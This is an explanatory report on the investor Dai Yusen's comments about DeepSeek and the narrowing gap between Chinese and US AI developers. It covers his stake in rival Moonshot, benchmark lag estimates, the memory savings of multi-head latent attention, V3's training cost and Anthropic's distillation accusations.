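# Dai Yusen on DeepSeek and the competition between Chinese and US model developers

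## Who is Dai Yusen, and what is on record about DeepSeek?

Dai Yusen (戴雨森) is a Chinese technology investor and a managing partner of ZhenFund, an early-stage venture capital firm. Dai's investments include Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that makes the Kimi models and competes directly with DeepSeek. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, began in 2023 as a side project of Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer. It became famous outside China in January 2025, when it released R1, a model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of their price. The release made investors rethink much of what they believed about the gap between Chinese and US developers.

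Dai's known comments on that competition date from May 2024 to mid-2026 and come mostly from long Chinese-language podcasts. He knows the Chinese developers well, and his firm has invested in one of them.

### Founder, then investor

The fullest account of Dai's career comes from ZhenFund, the venture capital firm he joined in 2017. Dai left Stanford at 22 to start a company in China with a partner. Other venture capitalists turned the pair down, but Bob Xu, one of ZhenFund's founders, gave them $200,000. Their first project failed within six months. They used their last 300,000 yuan to launch Jumei, an online retailer that grew to 10 billion yuan in annual revenue. Jumei listed in New York in 2014 at a market value of $4 billion, then lost 90% of that value.

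Dai now focuses on artificial intelligence. The firm's list of Dai's investments includes Moonshot, founded by Yang Zhilin; Genspark, which sells an AI research and office tool; and vLLM, widely used free software for running language models.

ZhenFund was an early investor in Manus, an "agent" that uses language models to carry out tasks of many steps by itself. Interviewers tend to introduce Dai as one of Manus's early investors, but ZhenFund credits the first cheque to Yuan Liu, another managing partner. When Dai speaks of "our" companies, he means the firm's.

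### From o1 to the fall in Nvidia's shares

Four terms recur in this report. Training is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Inference is the computation a trained model performs each time someone uses it. A model has open weights when its developer publishes the parameters, usually without the training data, so that others can run and adapt it. A reasoning model is trained, largely by reinforcement learning (rewarding attempts that succeed), to work through a long chain of steps before it answers.

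OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It showed that a model could give better answers by computing for longer when answering, and for a while no Chinese developer had anything equal to it. DeepSeek released V3, a general model without o1's long reasoning, that December, and R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. Both had open weights. Charles Mok of Stanford, in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, rated V3 equal to OpenAI's GPT-4o and R1 equal to o1 at about a tenth of o1's price, though o1 Pro, OpenAI's more expensive version, still gave better answers.

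The stock market reacted a week later, on 27 January, when Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that developers use for training and inference, fell 18% and lost $589 billion in market value. Investors feared that good models might need far fewer chips than they had assumed. Nvidia's shares rose about 9% the next day. By then DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's App Store in the United States and 51 other countries.

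DeepSeek seems to have been better known in China's AI community before December 2024 than Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *DeepSeek*, which says that people in that community rarely mentioned the company. In mid-2024 DeepSeek had released an earlier model, V2, and by Liang's account, which Mok repeats, its low price set off a price war that drew in ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Companies of that size do not cut prices in response to a developer nobody talks about. As an investor in Moonshot, Dai had good reason to watch DeepSeek well before R1, and his later recollections fit that.

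### A stake in a rival

As an early investor in Moonshot, Dai hears from people who build models like DeepSeek's, but he also gains when others think highly of Moonshot. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's products have overlapped since R1's release. The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, an American podcast episode made in response to R1, covered R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 together as new Chinese reasoning models.

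The money at stake has grown since. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Moonshot was preparing to list in Hong Kong and that DeepSeek was aiming to list on Shanghai's STAR market as early as the second quarter of 2027. Moonshot had just released K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Gordon (2026) compared its effect on markets to DeepSeek's in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*. An early shareholder such as ZhenFund would benefit most if public investors came to see Moonshot as DeepSeek's equal.

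Dai can benefit when DeepSeek does well, because its success makes foreign investors take all Chinese developers more seriously, including Moonshot. Genspark and Manus build on language models, so they benefit when somebody makes a strong model cheap, and vLLM becomes more useful as more open-weights models become available. Dai therefore has less reason to talk DeepSeek down than to argue that Chinese developers as a group have caught up and that DeepSeek is not the only one that matters.

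In a year-end podcast, What's Next|科技早知道's *年终总结2* (2025), Dai named the speed of the Chinese catch-up as the year's biggest surprise. Later, the host remarked that several teams had turned out to be as good as DeepSeek's, and Dai agreed that the old story of China having only one DeepSeek had not held up. Both statements may well be true, but they are the ones that most need evidence from someone without a stake.

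Dai did disclose the Moonshot investment in that podcast, and he admitted he had been worried about the Chinese developers at the end of 2024. Saying so at the time would have been against his interest. He said it a year later, when Kimi was doing well, so it did him little harm and made the recovery look more impressive.

ZhenFund almost certainly could not have owned part of DeepSeek before June 2026. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, described DeepSeek in its early days as wholly funded by High-Flyer, with no plans to raise money. Sacra, which researches private companies, says this remained so until the first outside round in June 2026. All of Dai's known comments on DeepSeek predate that round.

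For the period since, the answer is less certain. The June round brought in a little over 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) listed the main contributions:

- Liang Wenfeng, 20 billion yuan
- Tencent, 10 billion
- the battery maker CATL, 5 billion
- JD.com, NetEase and IDG Capital, 3 billion each
- China's national AI investment fund, 1 billion

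That adds up to 45 billion, which leaves at least 5 billion unattributed. Sacra counts twelve institutional investors in the round, and the list has six. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) reports that the valuation was revealed in a filing by Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker whose subsidiary had invested indirectly in the round. A further round of $15.9 billion reportedly followed in October.

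So a small or indirect ZhenFund holding is possible, but there is no evidence of one. F4 Fund's profile of ZhenFund lists Moonshot, Genspark and Manus among the firm's selected investments, but not DeepSeek. Investing in DeepSeek at a valuation of more than $50 billion would also be unusual for a firm that specialises in first cheques.

### What Dai said, and when

Six recordings matter here. They differ a great deal in how much weight they can bear.

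- 31 May 2024: a podcast recorded soon after DeepSeek-V2 and some seven months before V3. Whatever Dai said in it owes nothing to hindsight.
- About February 2025: a podcast on o1, R1 and agents, the closest in time to the fall in Nvidia's shares. Its exact date and title are unconfirmed.
- 14 December 2025: an episode of ZhenFund's own podcast, 此话当真's *与 Koji 的 2026 开年对谈* (2025), a conversation looking ahead to 2026. Only a short machine-written summary is to hand, and it names neither Dai nor DeepSeek.
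- Some time before the end of December 2025: an appearance on the podcast of the interviewer Zhang Xiaojun, known here only because the host of What's Next|科技早知道 mentions having heard it.
- 31 December 2025: the What's Next|科技早知道 episode itself, 90 minutes long, in which Dai looks back over the year. It is the fullest record of Dai's views on DeepSeek.
- Mid-2026: an interview that survives as a machine-written summary on the site Yopedia, without the name of the show or an exact date. It covers events up to May 2026 and does not mention DeepSeek.

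No comment by Dai on V3 when it came out, or on R1 in the week of the market fall, has come to light. The host of the year-end podcast recalls that Dai praised DeepSeek's team in an earlier episode, around the time the company first drew attention. That is plausible, but it rests on the host's memory.

The link between Dai and the ZhenFund episode of 14 December is a fairly safe inference. The summary of 此话当真 presents 2026 as the "Year of R", for return, research and remember. Two weeks later, Dai told the other host that research was one of the Rs from two earlier podcasts. The other speaker in the ZhenFund conversation was Dai's colleague Koji Yang, a venture partner at the firm, so one would not expect hard questions about the firm's investments.

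The year-end podcast is the main source, but its machine-made transcript is poor. It does not label the speakers, and it garbles names. ZhenFund appears as "politician fund", and the AI researchers Ilya Sutskever and Andrej Karpathy become one person called "Elias Andrey Capacity". Whole stretches of Chinese speech are rendered as nonsensical English. Even the "quotes" that the page credits to Dai are tidied versions of the transcript. Because of these problems, the podcast can at most be paraphrased.

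The missing speaker labels matter because host and guest often agree. Usually the content shows who is talking. Dai speaks as an investor in Kimi, while the host talks about building an AI browser and refers to Dai's earlier interviews. On that basis, the remark about Nvidia losing hundreds of billions of dollars is the host's, though readers could easily credit it to Dai.

Dai praises a DeepSeek release whose name is garbled in the transcript as "DeepSea VR". It appears to be V2, though a hurried reader could take it for R1. Dai places the release in the middle of the previous year, 2024, and connects it with multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with V2. This method compresses what a model stores about earlier text so that it needs less memory to run. If the release is V2, Dai is claiming to have seen original work at DeepSeek more than half a year before the rest of the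 world took notice. He was recalling this eighteen months later, and his claim could be checked against the podcast of 31 May 2024.

The mid-2026 interview is useful mainly because it shows how Dai responds to a forecast that was partly wrong. According to Yopedia, Dai had predicted that OpenAI's revenue would decline. In the interview, Dai thought this was partly right about subscriptions and advertising but wrong about sales of coding tools to companies, which had grown quickly. Dai then adjusted an investment portfolio accordingly, adding makers of storage and processors. Dai's rule, according to the summary, is "strong opinion, weakly held". An investor who works this way will sometimes contradict earlier statements, so a view Dai expressed in May 2024 cannot be assumed to hold in December 2025.

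## How far behind the US did Dai think Chinese developers were?

At the end of 2024 Dai thought Chinese developers were far behind the US and might find it even harder to catch up. A year later he thought they were close. He is not known to have given an estimate in months or benchmark points for either date. He gave both judgements on the year-end podcast of 31 December 2025, so the earlier one is a recollection.

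### From worry to surprise

On What's Next|科技早知道, Dai recalled that Chinese developers had been well short of chips, data and money at the end of 2024. When o1 then came out, he saw its method of computing for longer before answering, called test-time scaling, as a new scaling law, meaning another dependable way to improve models with more computation, on top of larger training runs. He wondered whether Chinese developers could still catch up. He did not explain the link, but the likely reason is that if computing for longer improves answers, a developer needs more chips to answer its users' questions, and the Americans had more chips.

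The worry also fits the view Dai says he held of the stock market at the time. Other investors were asking whether pretraining had reached its limits and whether spending on data centres would fall. Dai was firmly bullish because he saw coding tools and agents consuming huge numbers of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Inference on that scale requires many chips, so he would have had reason to worry about the side with fewer of them.

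Dai's pessimism was about right for that moment. *How far behind is open-source AI?* charts record-setting open-weights models and matches each one with the earliest proprietary model that had the same score on the Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, matched Claude 3 Opus, which had come out 9.8 months earlier, the widest gap in the chart.

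DeepSeek released R1 within weeks, on 20 January 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts it 130 days behind, using a different index from the same firm. OpenAI had released o1 in preview 130 days earlier, on 12 September 2024, so a Chinese developer had matched the model that alarmed Dai in a little over four months. Because the two indexes differ, the drop from ten months to four is approximate.

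Dai also went through the reasons for pessimism that people in general had held in 2024:

- China had too few chips.
- The best researchers were in Silicon Valley.
- The US labs were spending so much, and moving so fast, that nobody could catch them.

He presented these as common opinion, though they overlap with his own worries about chips and money. By December 2025 he had an answer to each. Chinese developers had found ways to cut costs, and they drew their researchers from much the same pool as US developers. On speed, he thought the US had made the kind of progress that a follower could keep up with.

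He changed his mind after the releases of R1 at the start of 2025 and of Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi K2 around the middle of the year. He added that two more Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, were about to list their shares. He had not expected Chinese models to come so close to US ones so quickly, though original work from China did not surprise him, since he had already seen some in DeepSeek-V2.

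### Was US progress in 2025 only incremental?

Dai acknowledged that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had moved fast in 2025. But he called their progress incremental compared with the leap at GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Because they were extending existing work, he thought, followers had a chance to catch up. Later in the conversation, he said that the limits of what models could do were expanding more slowly. He believed pretraining and reinforcement learning could still improve models a lot, but that another leap would need a research breakthrough.

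There are two claims here, one about how new the progress was and one about how fast.

Dai has a good case on novelty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, looked at data that OpenAI published in November 2026 and found little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining, above all from teaching models to reason. That helps explain R1. OpenAI's base models had hardly improved since GPT-4, so a Chinese developer with a base model near that level had one big new method to learn.

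Dai was probably wrong about the speed of progress even for 2025, which he called incremental. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the best score on this index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and then kept to the new pace. Progress in 2025 was therefore steady as well as fast, and steadiness may be what Dai meant by "incremental".

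The most striking evidence from 2026 concerns pretraining, in which a developer trains a model to predict the next token in a large body of text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the usual score with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to the fourth. Repeating this for every token in a test text and averaging the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities gives the log-perplexity, or loss, and a lower loss is better.

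In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published this score for the company's base models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code held back from training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the nonprofit evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it went from improving by about 2% a year to about 14% a year.

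This is hard to reconcile with a slowing frontier, and the gains came from pretraining, which Dai thought could produce no more leaps. But the factor of seven describes only one company and one kind of text. As Mowshowitz notes, OpenAI admits that the amount of test data is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Broader capability indexes show no matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesised in December that this mismatch might arise because models differ in how well they use long outputs.

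The pseudonymous gw (2026) offers another, more mundane explanation of the curve in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of research at once, around March 2026. If that is right, part of the lull that Dai saw in 2025 came from OpenAI's problems rather than a slowdown across the field.

Anthropic sped up too, and earlier. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR studied the company's progress separately and found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. So when Dai described a slowing frontier on the last day of 2025, one of his three leading labs had probably been accelerating for two months, though outsiders could hardly have known.

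If Chinese developers caught up because US progress was gradual, as Dai thought, faster US progress should have left them further behind. By Raschka's count, their lag at major releases shrank instead. R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out, Moonshot's K3 was 95 days behind in mid-2026, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. Even a constant lag in days would have meant a growing gap in ability if the leader was speeding up. Three flagship releases are a small sample, and they show Chinese developers at their best. But they suggest that Dai was right to be optimistic and that slow US progress was not the main reason Chinese developers caught up.

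### "Only one DeepSeek"

Dai agreed with the host of the year-end podcast that the teams behind Qwen and MiniMax were DeepSeek's equals, although many people after R1 had treated DeepSeek as an exceptional team that China would not produce again. He reasoned that an outlier usually implies a large base, so if a few founders are extraordinary, there are probably a hundred founders in all and perhaps ten who are very good.

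This is weak statistical evidence. DeepSeek had a hedge fund behind it, so its success was little evidence about start-ups that had to raise money from investors. The other developers' models are better evidence, and Dai could have used them to make his point much earlier. The idea that DeepSeek was a lone exception was doubtful from the start, because in early 2025 the German broadcaster DW (2025) reported that at least three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, had models said to match o1.

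Dai discussed **DeepSeek** in more detail than any other developer. He admired V2 for its multi-head latent attention and treated R1 as the first sign that Chinese developers were catching up that year. *How far behind is open-source AI?* found that V4 Pro was level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2026, 2.2 months behind the proprietary frontier. That is the smallest gap in the paper. No comment by Dai on V4 is known.

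Moonshot released Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. Moonshot did not publish its weights, so outsiders could not run it, and R1 took nearly all the attention. No remark by Dai about k1.5 is on record, which is surprising because he is an investor in Moonshot and could have cited it whenever somebody called DeepSeek unique. He cited K2 instead. The best evidence for his view has since come from Moonshot, whose K3.1 Pro led all open-weights models by December 2026 on the index that Raschka uses.

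Dai listed **Alibaba**'s Qwen among the releases that had surprised him but did not assess it separately. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025) gave Qwen more prominence, beginning its account of the year with R1 and ending with Silicon Valley start-ups building on Qwen. In September 2026, the Associated Press article *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) still listed Alibaba among the four companies catching up with the US, along with Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu).

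No comments by Dai on **ByteDance**'s models have been found. In the podcast he described the company as a giant with money, advertising power and distribution that start-ups should not try to outspend, and he mentioned its phone built around the Doubao assistant. That view fits an investor in small companies, but it leaves his account of the competition incomplete. Four weeks later, Caixin published an analysis titled *Why ByteDance Matters More Than DeepSeek in the Global AI Race* (2026). ByteDance also keeps its main models closed, so comparisons based on open weights exclude them.

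By mid-2026, analysts were making Dai's argument about other companies. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had topped a global ranking for agentic coding, and Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence said Moonshot's new Kimi showed that Zhipu's success "was not a one-off" (ChinaTechNews, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026).

### The gap in 2026

Raschka's method is the easiest to follow. He counts the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first scored as high as a given model to when that model's weights became public. K3.1 Pro matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old when K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November 2026, so the lag was 64 days. Willison (2026) records in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that customers could already use the model through Moonshot's paid service on 23 October, and counting to that day would cut the lag to 52 days.

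Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its own index and averages over several months. The undated analysis *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions. Bloomberg Intelligence compares Chinese with American models directly and gives the shortfall in performance as a percentage.

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Open weights against proprietary, Progress Index | 64 days on 4 November 2026, 93 days on 3 December |
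| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Open weights against proprietary, Intelligence Index | 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, mid-2026 |
| Epoch AI | Open weights against closed, Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months on average from January 2026, as of about May |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open weights against closed, 17 benchmarks | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews | Chinese against US models | 6% in June 2026, after 9% in May |

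All five figures compare models that outsiders can use. Four of them measure the gap between open and closed models, which differs slightly from the gap between China and the United States. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weights model in December 2026, was 175 days behind when its weights came out, so an American company can trail by more than Moonshot does. But because Chinese developers make the strongest open-weights models, these figures are a fair approximation of the gap between the countries.

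The best reason to doubt that the gap is as small as three months is that the open models were about twice as far behind on private tests as on public ones. Developers can tune a model to public test questions, either deliberately or by letting them slip into the training data.

Any single figure also depends heavily on the date. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better model, and then it drops. It changed a lot in the autumn of 2026. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes more than two months in which Chinese developers released only light "Flash" models while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released one flagship after another, and people in China began to ask whether domestic models were finished. K3.1 Pro was then expected to cut the gap between the best open and closed models on the Intelligence Index from 12 points to 3. By 4 December, K3.1 Pro was trailing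 by 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a record-low gap of about 3%. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months. China Daily, a state newspaper, had an interest in the smaller number, but the two reports contradict each other less than they seem to. Dai revised his own estimate after a year of strong Chinese releases, which is when the gap tends to look smallest.

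Unreleased models could make the true gap larger. Raschka acknowledges that the US labs may have privately reached the same scores earlier, and OpenAI's loss data include an internal model that is clearly better than GPT-6.2, the best model it had released. Chinese developers also have unreleased models, but a company that is behind and needs to attract customers and investors has less reason to hold back its best model.

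## Could Chinese developers keep up with fewer chips and less money?

Dai thought Chinese developers could keep up as long as someone else went first. On the year-end episode of What's Next|科技早知道, he reasoned that methods do not stay secret for long, so a developer that comes second can skip many of the experiments the leader had to run. A developer short of chips also works harder to cut costs. Some of the savings come from new methods, which US companies can then adopt. Dai's examples were multi-head latent attention (MLA) and Moonshot's work on Muon, an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training). He granted that distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, had also helped a good deal.

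MLA is the easiest part of this to check, because DeepSeek published the dimensions of its models.

### What MLA saves

A language model generates text one token at a time, using all the earlier tokens to produce each new one. To avoid repeating work, it stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token: a key, used to calculate how relevant the token is, and a value, which holds the information the model draws from it. This store, the KV cache, grows with the conversation, and the chip has to read through it for every new token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains that memory speed then becomes the bottleneck, while much of the chip's computing power sits idle.

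In ordinary attention, each layer of the model has many "heads", and each head stores its own keys and values. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 61 layers with 128 heads each, and each head works with 128 numbers. MLA stores much less. In each layer, it multiplies the token's representation by a matrix that shrinks it from 7,168 numbers to 512, and it stores the result instead of the keys and values. Two other matrices later rebuild the keys and values for all 128 heads. DeepSeek trains these matrices with the rest of the model, so the compression adapts to what the model uses. Another 64 numbers, shared by all the heads, carry the token's position in the text, which needs separate treatment.

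The memory for one token, at two bytes per number, is then:

| | Ordinary attention | MLA |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per layer | 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 | 512 + 64 = 576 |
| Numbers in 61 layers | 1,998,848 | 35,136 |
| Bytes | 3,997,696 (about 4 MB) | 70,272 (about 70 KB) |

So MLA cuts the cache by a factor of 57. A conversation of 128,000 tokens, the most V3 accepts, takes up 9 GB with MLA. With ordinary attention it would take up 512 GB, more than six of DeepSeek's 80 GB chips can hold. *KV-LTM* (2026), a paper on long-term memory for AI assistants, arrives at the same 70,272 bytes per token, but notes that the saving is lost if the software running the model stores the rebuilt keys and values instead of the compressed numbers.

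The factor of 57 overstates MLA's advantage, because by 2024 few developers of large models still used ordinary attention. Most let groups of heads share their keys and values. Zhao and colleagues compare V3 with two models of that kind, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 328 KB per token and Meta's Llama-3.1 405B at 516 KB. V3 needs about a fifth as much memory as the Qwen model and about a seventh as much as the Llama model. DeepSeek's V2 report gives a third figure, a cut of 93.3%, by comparing V2 with the company's own previous large model. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) wrongly presents that figure as a comparison with standard attention.

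Even a factor of five is a lot for a company with few chips. Customers noticed the low price of DeepSeek's V2, which was 1 yuan per million tokens, about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Prices are only a rough guide to costs, though. Liang Wenfeng said in July 2024 that DeepSeek earned a small margin on V2, while Patel and colleagues suspected in January 2025 that DeepSeek was selling at cost to win market share.

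Dai's argument requires that scarcity produced MLA, which is only partly true going by Liang's account in the July 2024 interview, translated by Schneider and colleagues. Liang did want more capability from limited resources. But the idea came from a young researcher who had studied how attention methods had evolved and thought of designing an alternative, and DeepSeek then formed a team that spent months getting it to work. A company needs some slack to spend months on an idea that may fail, and DeepSeek was, according to the interviewer, the only Chinese company outside the tech giants with 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Most Chinese companies, including ones with far fewer chips, were copying the design of Meta's Llama at the time.

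The effects of scarcity are clearer in V3. DeepSeek trained it on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for China that computes as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek designed V3 to exchange less data between chips. The model sends each token to at most four groups of chips, and DeepSeek wrote software that transfers most of the remaining data while the chips are computing. A developer with unrestricted chips would have had less reason to do this.

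Muon is the weaker of Dai's examples. The American researcher Keller Jordan introduced it in 2024, and Moonshot made it work for very large models. DeepSeek trained V3 with AdamW, the usual choice. Muon therefore shows how quickly a good method spreads from the US to China, which also supports Dai's case, but it is weaker evidence of Chinese originality.

MLA has also spread beyond DeepSeek. Moonshot used it in 7 of the 27 layers of its Kimi Linear model, and *KV-LTM* puts the growing part of that model's cache at just 8,064 bytes per token. Patel and colleagues expected Western labs to copy DeepSeek's published improvements almost immediately. In March 2026, *Two Loops*, a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, described key Chinese advances in architecture and training as industry standards. That vindicates Dai's view that US companies could learn from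 Chinese ones. It also limits how much these savings can help China compete, since a US lab with ten times the chips can apply the same method to all of them.

### What did V3 cost?

The figure of about $6 million that alarmed investors in January 2025 comes from a small table in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. It counts the hours for which the chips ran:

- 2,664,000 hours of pretraining
- 119,000 hours of teaching the model to handle longer texts
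- 5,000 hours of post-training

That makes 2,788,000 GPU hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour, the total is $5.576 million. On DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s, the work would take 57 days.

The number of hours is believable. Zhao and colleagues put the computation at about 250 billion operations per token, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, for a total of 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in the reported pretraining hours, each chip had to perform about 386 trillion operations a second. That is roughly 40% of an H800's nominal speed with 16-bit numbers and 20% of its nominal speed with the 8-bit numbers that DeepSeek used for much of the work. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* likewise finds it implausible that DeepSeek misreported the cost.

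V3 was cheap to train largely because it is a mixture of experts, a design in which only a small part of the model handles each token. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. Llama-3.1 405B uses all of its parameters for every token and needs almost ten times as much computation. DeepSeek presented its 8-bit training as a first at such a scale, but Patel and colleagues write that leading US labs had been doing it for some time.

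The $5.6 million leaves out most of DeepSeek's costs. The company wrote that the figure excludes earlier research and test runs. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips, since the $2 rent is notional for a company that mostly runs its own data centres. The $10,000 listed for post-training is small partly because V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series, and the table has no entry for training that model. DeepSeek later put the training cost of R1 at $294,000, according to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*.

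Patel and colleagues of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion and that running them cost another $944 million, for a total of about $2.5 billion. This total covers different costs from DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure, though some readers took it as proof that DeepSeek had lied. The $5.6 million is the cost of renting the chips for one successful training run, while the $2.5 billion covers years of hardware that DeepSeek shares with its parent fund, High-Flyer, and uses for research, serving customers and trading.

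The larger sum matters more to Dai's argument, because nobody could have developed V3 from scratch with only $6 million. The fairest comparison is between single training runs, and Patel and colleagues estimate that the run for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost tens of millions of dollars. V3's run cost several times less, which is impressive, but that gap is far smaller than the one between $6 million and the billions that US labs were raising.

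Some of that saving came from building V3 later than GPT-4o. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of four each year, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested as much as ten. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, seven months before V3. At those rates, a developer in any country should have been able to match GPT-4o in December with between a quarter and a half of the computation it took.

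### How much does a follower save?

Dai gave no number for the follower's advantage, but participants in a closed-door meeting on DeepSeek estimated that followers need a tenth of the computing power that explorers do, because explorers have to train many models to find out which approach works. Li Guangmi, founder of the investment firm Shixiang, had invited dozens of researchers, investors and practitioners to the meeting on 26 January 2025, the day before Nvidia's fall. Geopolitechs, in *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek*, and Schneider and colleagues both published the anonymous summary of the meeting in English. The summary includes no data to support the estimate, and there is no evidence that Dai attended.

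Six months earlier, Liang had seemed to claim the opposite. He estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power as the world's best to get the same result. He attributed one doubling to less efficient model designs and training, and another to getting less out of their data.

Both estimates could be right, because Liang was comparing single training runs and the Shixiang group was also counting failures. Suppose a leader tries ten approaches, each using one unit of computation, to find one that works. A follower that knows which one works can skip the other nine. Even if its single run takes four times the computation, it uses four units, compared with the leader's ten. V3 suggests that DeepSeek had closed much of Liang's fourfold gap by the end of 2024.

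The advantage has limits that Dai did not discuss. It doesn't reduce the computation needed for inference, because a follower with as many users as the leader has to answer as many questions. It also shrinks when a method is expensive to carry out as well as to discover. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek had caught up with o1 so fast because reasoning was a new field in which small amounts of computation still produced large gains, and they expected the gap to widen as the leaders scaled up. The gap, measured by the lags at major releases, had narrowed by late 2026, which favours Dai's view.

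The Shixiang group was less impressed by Chinese originality than Dai was. It admired DeepSeek's thrift and research culture but concluded that China was still replicating other people's solutions, and that the next gap would depend on who came up with the next idea as big as reasoning. Dai said Chinese developers were catching up and inventing at the same time. MLA is evidence for his view, but it made an existing kind of model cheaper, and neither of his examples is the new kind of model the Shixiang group was asking for.

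### How much came from distillation?

On 23 February 2026, less than eight weeks after Dai's podcast appeared, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying its Claude models. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the developers used resellers to get around this.

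| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, tool use |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | agents, coding, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive ones |

Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses and other technical data, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release. If that is accurate, it helps explain how a follower can stay only a few months behind. The three companies do not appear to have replied publicly, and Dai, whose firm has a stake in one of them, does not appear to have commented.

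DeepSeek's share is under 1% of the total, but 150,000 well-chosen answers could still make a difference to a model's reasoning, since the last stage of R1's fine-tuning used only about 800,000 examples. Anthropic does not say when DeepSeek's campaign took place, so it can't be used to explain V3 or R1. In a paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged that V3's training data contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models. According to TechSpot, they called this incidental, a result of collecting text from the web. Patel and colleagues also believed that DeepSeek had used data from OpenAI's models.

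Anthropic concludes that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Dai had said that distillation brought real gains but explained only part of the progress. The two views are closer than they sound, and both parties have an interest in how much weight distillation is given. Anthropic competes with all three companies and supports export controls.

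Distillation transfers a model's behaviour. A developer can learn from Claude's answers how to plan a programming task, but not how to shrink a KV cache, as MLA does. So distillation may account for a good part of what Chinese models can do, but not for the inventions that made them cheap to run, and Dai was right to treat these separately.

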